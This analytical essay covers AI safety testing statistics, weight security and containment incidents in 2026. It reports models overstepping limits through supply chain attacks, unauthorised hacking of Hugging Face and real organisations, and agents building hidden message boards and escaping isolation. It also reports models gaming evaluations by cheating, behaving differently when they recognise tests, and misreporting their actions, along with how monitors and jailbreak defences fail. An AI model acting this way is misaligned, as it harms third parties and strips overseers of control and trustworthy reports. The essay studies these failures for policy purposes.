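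The June directive against Anthropic's models makes Le Pogam's worry about officials harder to dismiss. A requirement to go to court, as in Anthropic's draft bill, would offer some protection against political abuse, but it would also slow an honest regulator with good reason to act at once.

### Voters and Congress

Wiblin reports that four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. He adds that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly and only 2% too slowly. He doesn't name the pollsters or give the exact wording of the questions, so someone who wants to "keep AI safety rules" might be thinking of California's disclosure law or of a ban on superintelligence. The figures are good evidence that most voters would accept some delay for safety, but they don't show support for any particular halt.

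Democrats made large gains in the November midterm elections and, by Wiblin's count, will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every Democrat supported a bill, four Republican senators would be enough to reach the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so supporters would also need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin doubts they could currently get those votes for anything strong enough to be useful.

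Wiblin expects this to change only after an incident at least as shocking as the attack on Hugging Face, and thinks campaigners would then unite behind the slogan "ban superintelligence". Legislators might have only days or weeks to write the law, so he wants people to draft it now. The definition of superintelligence would be a sensible place to start, since Sanders and Casar have already published two definitions.

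## Can tests show that a model is safe enough?

Nearly every position described so far depends on tests. Even the pause proposed by Sanders and Casar would be replaced by reviews of individual models.

### Can, cannot and will not

A tester could try to show that a model can break into a company's network, that it cannot, or that it will not because its training or the safeguards around it stop it. These claims need very different amounts of evidence.

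Even if the model has failed before, one success is enough to show that it can break in, as long as the tester checks that the success was genuine.

Showing that a model cannot do something is harder than showing that it can, because a model may fail a test when the testers wrote poor instructions, supplied the wrong tools or stopped too early. Britain's AISI reports that raising the limit on computing power during a test changes both a model's measured ability and the apparent speed of progress. A finding that a model cannot do a task therefore applies to the computing budget used in the test, and an attacker with more money may do better.

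Such a finding is still useful when the model falls far short. METR, for example, measures a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. METR judged the model a low-risk step up from its predecessor, unlikely to automate AI research or to copy itself and spread beyond anyone's control. If automating research requires completing projects that last weeks, a model that fails about half of three-hour tasks is far from being able to do it, and a somewhat better test would probably lead to the same conclusion.

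The hardest claim to support is that a model will not do something, because that claim covers every situation in which people will use the model, including those no tester has thought of.

### What 300 clean runs allow

If a model behaves well in all of 300 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be well above zero. With a failure rate of p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

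(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 300 trials the bound is 1%. A model that fails once in every 100 uses could therefore pass, and over a million uses it would fail about 10,000 times. The true rate may be much lower, but 300 trials can't show that. To lower the bound to one in a million, the tester would need three million trials without a failure. A single failure would raise the bound by more than half.

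Whether 10,000 failures are tolerable depends on the kind of failure. A company can apologise for rude answers, but a model isn't safe enough if even one of those failures is a usable method for making a pathogen. Testers can't afford to run enough trials to show that the rate of such failures is low enough.

Large tests are better at comparing models. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra through a simulation built from tasks that its staff had given its coding tool, Codex. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 serious flags for misbehaviour in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A gap of that size is very unlikely to be due to chance. But Astra's rate is still about 630 per million tasks, and the flagged cases included bypassing a safeguard on a live system and using a credential it had found to read private messages.

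### Why real use is different

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the situations in which the model will be used, but usually neither is true. Testers often write one scenario and vary its wording 50 times, which gives them much less information than 50 different scenarios would. After release, customers connect the model to software that the testers never saw, leave it running for days, or have hundreds of copies work together.

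Attackers make the problem worse because they search for failures. By December 2025, AISI had found a way around the safeguards of every system it had tested, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. Over several generations of models, the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safety rules on almost any subject, had grown from minutes to several hours. This progress will stop many casual users. But if a safeguard fails for one prompt in 10,000, an attacker who finds that prompt can reuse it and post it online.

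A high refusal rate can also make a model look safer than it is against a persistent attacker. If a model refuses 95% of disguised requests and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of getting through at least once. The real figure could be lower if the company spots and blocks the account, or higher if the attacker learns from each refusal.

### Tests that found real dangers

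Testers have been most successful at measuring what models can do. AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which takes an attacker 32 steps to fully control, and estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the network in six of ten attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The newer version also became the first model to complete a second simulated network, in three of ten attempts.

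Three successes in ten attempts show that the model can do it, but they are poor evidence of how often it will succeed, since they are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The rise from three to six could easily be chance. The success on the second network is better evidence that the newer version improved, because no model had managed it before.

AISI wrote that Mythos Preview was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but that it couldn't say whether the model would get through good defences. Some people thought even this cautious assessment had caused too much alarm. Epoch AI records their argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, yet its launch didn't lead to a catastrophe. They are right that a high score doesn't mean harm will follow. But the score may still have been accurate,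 since the public version of GPT-5.5 had safeguards and criminals may take months to adopt a new tool.

To test models against stronger defences, AISI spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with no deliberate way in. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI published the results on 1 December. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168.

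In AISI's experiment, a setup error let the models start further inside the network than intended, although without any passwords. No security team was watching, and AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against hacking. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

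The result also shows how quickly a finding that AI can't do something can go out of date. Someone who had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol would have concluded that the network was beyond AI's abilities, but OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about two months after METR published its review of Sol. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, also reports a sharp increase in hacking ability, measured on tasks that used current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws.

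### Testing how a model behaves

AISI also tested whether GPT-6 Astra would stay within the limits it was given. In a simulation published in September 2026, the model had a security task and could see software outside the task's scope. In 29.2% of runs, it completed a supply chain attack on that software, slipping harmful code into a program other people use. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra still attacked occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits explicit.

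This is strong evidence that the model sometimes oversteps, at least with its hacking filters off, as they were here. GPT-5.5's clean record is much weaker evidence that it never would. Even 100 clean runs would have been consistent with it overstepping 3% of the time.

In OpenAI's simulation, by contrast, Astra had received about half as many serious flags as Sol, and OpenAI described it as better at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. Both results can be true, because OpenAI used ordinary coding work, while AISI used past incidents to design a situation in which an attack was tempting. But anyone who had seen only one of these tests would have ranked the two models with confidence, and possibly in the wrong order for the use they had in mind.

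Behavioural tests can also stop a release. OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model sometimes went beyond its authorised task without checking back, and did not always accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the company had been trying to make the model more persistent on difficult tasks, and had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised actions.

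OpenAI gave up a valuable product launch because of test results, so in at least this case a company's testing was more than a show. The case is less reassuring as a model for regulation, because OpenAI chose the tests, set the passing standard and judged the result itself. Jain said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, but the reporting didn't identify the evaluations. The problem was also fairly easy to see, and a model that overstepped rarely, or hid it well, might have passed.

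### One model, three scores

In June 2026 METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon and got three very different answers. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden methods instead of solving the task. METR (2026) had to decide how to score those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
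| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it didn't consider any of the three figures robust. A model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task, but finding the hidden answers may itself take considerable skill, which is a reason to count the attempt as a success. Leaving out the cheating attempts avoids that choice, but it removed all the data on several of the long tasks that mattered most.

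The choice of scoring rule could decide a legal case. If a law required extra safeguards for models with a time horizon above 40 hours, Sol would be exempt under one scoring rule and covered under the other two. METR still concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, but it based this on other test scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI progress. That is a reasonable judgement by experienced people, but a regulator would have more trouble defending it in court than a measurement.

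Every model that AISI checked for cheating in its hacking tests attempted it, according to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, so Sol isn't unusual. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4, The Decoder reports. AISI regards its figures as minimum estimates because its automated monitor may miss cases. Staff also read the records before publishing a capability score, and AISI believes that no undetected cheating has inflated its results. More capable models didn't cheat more often, so better training may reduce the problem. But this checking takes time, and evaluators may have only a few weeks before a launch.

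### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. It matters because a model that detects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning that given one transcript of each kind, it would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

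A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published with the model in September 2025, reported that the model remarked on being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. In February 2026 the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had declined to give a formal assessment. The model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo didn't expect to learn much about the model's alignment without a lot more work.

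There is also evidence that awareness of being tested changes how models behave. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of being tested, so the researchers couldn't rule out that this awareness explained part of the improvement.

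The effect on the statistics depends on how often the model recognises a test. Suppose a model would misbehave in real use but never does so when it recognises a test. If it recognises 13% of 300 trials, 261 remain informative, and the upper bound on its misbehaviour rate rises from 1% to about 1.15%. If it recognises 80%, 60 trials are informative and the bound is 5%. If it recognises all of them, a clean record provides no evidence of how it would behave in real use. Researchers can count how often a model mentions a test, but they have no reliable count of how often it recognises one without mentioning it.

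AISI named the model's awareness of being tested as the main limitation of its September results for Astra. This undermines the results less than it would undermine a clean result, because Astra attacked anyway, but it might have taken more risks because it thought nothing was real. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's bad behaviour was easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also have caught something worse. If future models show far fewer faults, METR may worry more, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. Evaluators would then need another way to tell a safer model from one that is better at passing tests.

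More realistic tests would help, but they can also be dangerous. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking test in which AISI gave models access to the live internet, and some of them took unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

### A trial with real people

For biological weapons, the important question is how much a model helps a person. Exam questions about virology don't measure this, because someone may know the facts and still ruin the experiment. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues therefore ran a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, published in 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a set of practical tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. Some could use AI models and the internet, while the others had only the internet.

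Only 5.2% of people with AI and 6.6% of those without it completed the core sequence of tasks. This is weak reassurance, because the percentages represent about four people with AI and five without. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from nine percentage points in favour of the internet group to six in favour of the AI group, so the trial can't rule out that AI nearly doubled the success rate.

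The results on individual tasks were slightly different. The AI group did better on four of the five, and the researchers later estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The interval around that estimate ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62, which would be a worryingly large benefit.

This design is far better than a multiple-choice exam, and the results cast doubt on the strongest claims about how much the models of mid-2025 could help beginners. But the trial took months, a working laboratory and more than 150 volunteers, and developers had released newer models by the time the results appeared. Halving the width of the intervals would require about four times as many people. No developer could repeat such a trial before every release. The trial also leaves out trained biologists, who may matter most and might gain more or less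 from a model than beginners would.

### Deeper access and embedded evaluators

Evaluators usually respond to these problems by asking for more access. For its test of Sol, METR received the model's chain of thought (the written reasoning it produces while working), information about incidents inside OpenAI, and a version of the model without the usual safeguards. Without this access, METR would have been much less likely to notice the cheating or judge how serious it was.

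But the chain of thought may become less useful. AISI found that models often didn't mention their cheating there and, when asked, described it as wrong less than half the time. OpenAI found that Astra had become better at controlling what appears in its reasoning, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Evaluators will need other evidence, such as records of what the model did and measurements of its internal workings.

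METR argues that a traditional test before release cannot show whether training has merely taught a model to evade monitoring. To check this, evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems. This is the best argument for embedding them in the company, as Amodei proposes and OpenAI has begun to do. They could see how training changed the model and read the records of its real work for staff. Studying real work also reduces the problem of evaluation awareness, because there is no artificial test for the model to recognise.

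But an embedded evaluator depends on the company. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post about Sol, and the company could have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR says OpenAI didn't make it change any conclusions, but it still warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A law could fix this by giving evaluators the right to report to a regulator without the company's permission, though it wouldn't end the shortage of qualified people.

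### Watching the model after release

OpenAI now monitors many uses of its models for misbehaviour. Monitoring solves the problem of unrepresentative trials because the sample is real use. If a perfect monitor found no misbehaviour in a million uses, the upper bound on the rate of misbehaviour would fall to three in a million, compared with one in 100 after 300 clean laboratory trials.

Rare failures are the hardest for a monitor to handle. Suppose ten uses in a million are dangerous, and a monitor catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of harmless ones. It will probably catch all ten, but it will also raise about 1,000 false alarms. If the company automatically stops every flagged use, it will interrupt about 100 legitimate uses for each dangerous one. Staff could review the flags first, but a fast attack may be over before they look.

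Monitoring is good for finding and correcting frequent, minor failures before they add up, but poor for learning about a failure that does irreparable damage the first time it happens. It also doesn't cover the copies that other people run of a model with public weights.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, with evidence for each step. Engineers use them for nuclear plants and railways, and AISI has published templates for AI. A developer might argue that a model probably can't design a new pathogen, that if it could, a filter would catch most requests to do so, and that monitoring would stop most users who got past the filter.

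A safety case based on several layers of protection is appealing because it doesn't depend on any single test. If three layers each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all three fail together once in 1,000 cases. But the failures may have a common cause. For example, one way of disguising a request could defeat both the filter and the monitor, and all three layers might then fail together in closer to one in 100 cases. Much of the work of checking a safety case is finding these shared causes, and there is no standard method for doing so.

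The easiest safety case to make is that a model can't do something dangerous, because no safeguard is needed against something it can't do. Developers are becoming less able to make that case for hacking. OpenAI's own tests found that Astra could break out of a browser's protections and combine several flaws to take full control of a hardened operating system, and the company concluded that the model had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's case for releasing Astra therefore has to rest on safeguards and on how the model behaves, and these are the claims that tests support least well. The same will probably happen in other fields as models improve. Developers who relied on a model's inability will then need better evidence, which will also be harder to get.

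A written safety case is still worth requiring, even though its assumptions may be wrong, because the company has to list them and outsiders can then challenge the weakest one.

### What would settle the question

The most informative experiment would test how well evaluators can predict a model's failures. Before each release, independent evaluators would estimate how often the model would fail in particular ways and give an upper bound for each. Monitors would then count the failures in real use. If the bounds held for several generations of models from several developers, governments would have good reason to let companies release models based on such tests. If real failures repeatedly exceeded the bounds, the case for slowing development until the tests improved would be much stronger.

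Evaluators should also be tested on models that other researchers have secretly trained to misbehave under rare conditions. An evaluator who misses half of these should not be certifying that an ordinary model is free of such behaviour. The test should include new kinds of misbehaviour, because AISI based its September simulation on past incidents and calls detecting new kinds of failure "an urgent and open technical question".

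Good results in both experiments would justify confidence only about failures that happen often enough to count. Nobody can run enough trials, or wait for enough disasters, to measure the rate of a catastrophe expected once in a billion uses. For catastrophes that rare, deciding whether the model is safe enough depends on how much risk a society will accept and whether other safeguards would work if the model failed.

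## Can security measures contain a dangerous model?

When tests can't show that a model is safe, its developer has to keep thieves from copying it, customers from misusing it and the model itself from acting outside its limits. Success at one doesn't make up for failure at another. For example, a filter that blocks every dangerous request to a company's service can't prevent misuse of a stolen copy running in someone else's data centre.

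### Keeping the weights from thieves

RAND (2024) identified 38 kinds of attack that could let a thief copy a model's weights, from deceiving an employee to a military takeover. It estimated that an amateur would have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software behind a model, while the most capable state hackers would have more than an 80% chance.

In the full report, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out which attacker each of the five security levels should stop:

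| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Off-the-shelf security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Good security practice across the company |
| SL3 | Organised criminals and insiders | Few copies of the weights, few people with access, outside red teams |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Much stricter isolation, and close checks on staff and suppliers |
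| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolated networks, and specially secured hardware and buildings |

A company has to block many routes at once, because a thief needs only one to steal a model's weights. An attacker who tries 31 independent routes, each with a 2% chance of success, will succeed about 47% of the time (1 − 0.98^31). This is why RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls against 31 of the most feasible attacks. RAND's researchers think a company could introduce the controls in stages within six to 12 months.

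The leading companies reportedly haven't got that far. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Reuters couldn't verify this, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. But Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, said on the record that they are "not even fully" at SL3. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic called its security insufficient against state-backed hackers using advanced techniques and against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic also said that no leading developer had reached the necessary level.

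In April, Anthropic had already given security priority over other work and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had also cut the number of accounts with standing access to the weights and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. If a company can do all that and still expect a foreign intelligence service to defeat its security, the upper security levels must be very demanding.

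No company can reach SL5 just by buying existing security products. When RAND defined the level in 2024, some of the necessary measures weren't yet feasible. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt at detailed requirements, assumes attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for a national programme to develop the hardware, software, facilities and staff checks, so that the United States could reach SL5 if doing so became strategically important.

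Much of the burden of stronger security would be slower development. In *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, Gupta reports Rosen's view that stronger protection means cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and letting fewer employees in. Researchers who need permission to access the weights run fewer experiments. Companies in a race have a strong reason to delay these measures, which supports the view of Anne Neuberger, a former senior American security official, that they "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

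Current law demands little security. The EU's Code of Practice requires roughly SL3, and more only if the developer itself expects state attackers, while the three American state laws set no minimum level. Wiblin thinks it "entirely possible" that China is already stealing American model weights, though he doesn't point to a particular theft. He suggests that Congress could make companies fix their security before they train more powerful models. A company that couldn't meet the standard would have to stop training, so a strict enough rule would work as a pause.

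Even perfect protection of the weights would leave other ways to copy a model's abilities, such as training on its answers. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) explains that foreign developers also buy logs of conversations other people have had through legitimate accounts, which are hard for an AI company to detect. Research methods are even harder to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that an employee can give some of them away in a brief conversation. But a rival who learns a method still has to pay for the training run, while someone who steals the weights can use the model at once.

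### Layers against misuse

Developers usually combine several protections against misuse. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and run separate filters that check requests and answers and block the worst ones. Customers who want fewer restrictions may have to prove who they are, and developers may limit the most capable version to selected organisations. An attacker who gets around the model's refusal training still has to get the answer past the filter, and may lose their account after a few failed attempts.

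Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's risk disclosures. Fable 5 has broader filters and is on general release, while Mythos 5 is available only by invitation. Because the underlying model is equally capable in both, Fable 5 depends on its filters for much of its safety.

The filters are improving, but AISI's universal jailbreaks showed that they don't stop every skilled attacker. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, Anthropic credits official testers with materially improving its defences.

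Evidence from real use is more mixed. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) covers abuse of its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models between December 2025 and August 2026. The Mythos line, which has limited access, is not on that list. This may mean that limiting access works, but a model with few users will also produce few cases. Anthropic thinks attackers gain more from using AI to work faster and on more targets throughout an operation than from having it write exploits. That makes filtering harder, because many steps in an attack, such as summarising documents, look harmless by themselves.

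Filters also give no protection where they aren't running. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling companies also gained access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they had access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biology. Nobody took any model weights, and Anthropic closed the route in April 2026, on the same day it learned of the access from an outside tip.

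Gaps like these can matter more than the quality of the filter. Suppose a filter stops 99.9% of the dangerous requests it checks, but 2% of dangerous requests come through a route where it is turned off. About 2.1% of dangerous requests will get through, roughly 95% of them by the unfiltered route. Making the filter ten times better would hardly change the total, so an auditor might learn more from a list of exceptions than from another attempt to break the filter.

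Strict filters can also block legitimate security work. When Hugging Face investigated the July attack on its servers, the safeguards on Anthropic's models misclassified the investigators' work as an attack and blocked it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models instead.

### When anyone can download the weights

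Once a developer publishes a model's weights, most of these layers no longer work. People can run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't filter requests, check identities or close accounts. The model is still trained to refuse harmful requests, but users can undo that training. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, calls the safeguards on such models "effectively meaningless". Removing dangerous material from the training data protects somewhat better, because the model never learns it, but a determined user may be able to teach it to the model later.

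How much this matters depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the open-weight model Kimi K3, says K3 trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall but beats Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. Moonshot is assessing its own product, but if it is right, open models have already caught up on some tasks but not others, so a single figure in months can't describe the lag. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open ones, to "soon reach comparable capabilities" to the models that attacked Hugging Face.

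Controls on closed models therefore give defenders time to prepare. If open models reach a dangerous ability eight months after closed ones, defenders have those eight months. That could be very useful against hacking, since software companies can repair flaws before attackers have the same tools. It is less useful against biological weapons, because vaccines and better ventilation take much longer than software repairs.

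In July more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They accept that the risks are real, but argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers' and that openness lets more people find and fix flaws. Hugging Face's investigation is a good example. The argument is strong where defence can keep up with attack, but weak for a model that could help someone make a pathogen. A legislator who accepts both points would regulate the decision to publish, because the developer can't withhold the model after that.

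### Hugging Face, May to July

The third task, keeping a model within its limits, looked fairly theoretical until the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the attack back to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a message for other agents through a system not meant for that. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet without permission. An OpenAI team noticed both problems late that month, but the people who handled an outage in early July didn't grasp how significant these problems were, and the company restarted its hacking evaluations after repairs.

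The agents, most of which were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, soon re-established their message board. By 12 July they had broken into Hugging Face and were running code on dozens of its servers. They obtained a limited amount of private data. They also attacked OpenAI's own network and gained full control of one research cluster. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack.

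The agents were trying to pass a test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Many agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but believed the scoring system would reject it unless they could also show a proper solution. The scoring system didn't require one, so the attack gained them nothing. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

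OpenAI has since isolated its test systems more strictly. It also requires automated monitoring of models' reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluations. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they are expected to pause the activity. That may be too long, because during the July attack one agent hesitated only until another told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. OpenAI says it eventually wants shutdown to be fully automatic in severe cases.

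OpenAI also found that the instructions and software around its public ChatGPT service can make the model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this test. It says its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. Both findings suggest that OpenAI had useful safeguards but hadn't switched them on for its most dangerous tests. However, the findings come from OpenAI itself, which by then knew what to look for.

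Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the independent investigators, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the missed warnings in May and the takeover of OpenAI's own cluster on 19 July, the events that reveal most about how well the company controls its models.

### Anthropic and the British institute

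OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of 141,006 test runs ended in unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models involved were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. The rate was about one run in 23,500, so a few hundred trial runs would almost certainly not have included such a case.

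Opus 4.7 got into a company's database containing several hundred rows of real data. Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code library, where the software stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 systems, including one at a security company. The research model broke into a third organisation, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

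Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as bad. The security company Irregular had built all four test environments. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote RAND's report on protecting weights, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, so inexperience can't explain these mistakes.

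Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to follow a set of rules. Testers should keep internet access off by default and confirm that it is off before every evaluation, check that the task can be solved, tell the model what it may not touch, and run a monitor that can end the test. The company has also built a monitor that blocks an attempted escape before the model can carry it out.

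Britain's AISI had its own incident between 25 and 28 July. It ran hacking challenges 122 times with seven models, and ten of those runs produced the 19 unauthorised actions it reported in August. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to try to persuade the volunteer in charge of an open-source project to accept harmful code, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence that anyone came to harm, but says that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. It stopped all the runs within an hour of the first alert.

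These actions occurred in nine of 43 runs with Mythos 5 and one of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the 19 actions came from a single agent's long effort, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. Because the runs weren't independent, they are poor evidence of how often either model would do this elsewhere. AISI now requires a specific reason for granting internet access and is adding monitors that can block an action during a test.

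Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second independent tester disclosed further cases on 4 August, the same day as AISI.

### Were these just configuration mistakes?

Anthropic's first explanation, in July, was that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. It had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open. On this view, when a model attacks a real company that it believes is part of an exercise, the fault is mainly the developer's, and the remedy is to check that the test environment is isolated.

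Anthropic still believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the test environments had been sealed as intended. Testers can check a connection before each run, and all the organisations have tightened their procedures. The filters on Fable 5 would also have blocked the three incidents Anthropic studied in depth.

But Anthropic has withdrawn much of its original defence. Its researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model became more willing to admit that it might do harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says that the model's reasoning was biased towards treating everything as a simulation and that its behaviour was reckless. In a simulated version of a similar test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The rate for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 was lower but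 still alarming, at about 30%.

Some new monitors that Anthropic tested, which review a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's mistaken reasoning that nothing was real. The monitors that block actions as they happen caught it. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026).

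The three organisations also made different mistakes. Anthropic and Irregular thought internet access was off, while AISI had deliberately left it on. OpenAI had tested its isolation and believed it was sound, but its agents found flaws that nobody knew about. Better checking would have prevented the first failure and a more cautious policy would have prevented the second, but neither would reliably stop a model that can find new flaws in its isolation. As models get better at hacking, more of the failures are likely to be like OpenAI's.

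Detection is the other weak point in the defence. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar notes that the earliest incident disclosed in July went unnoticed for about three months, and that the company started looking two days after OpenAI's announcement. People can correct a misconfiguration only after they find it, and Anthropic might not have looked if another company hadn't had a worse accident first.

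### Rules that begin at release come too late

None of these incidents involved a model on general release with its normal safeguards. But Hugging Face wasn't OpenAI's customer in the test, and the volunteer whom AISI's agent tried to deceive hadn't agreed to take part. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compares this to a new aeroplane that crashed during a test flight "and fell on people who weren't even passengers".

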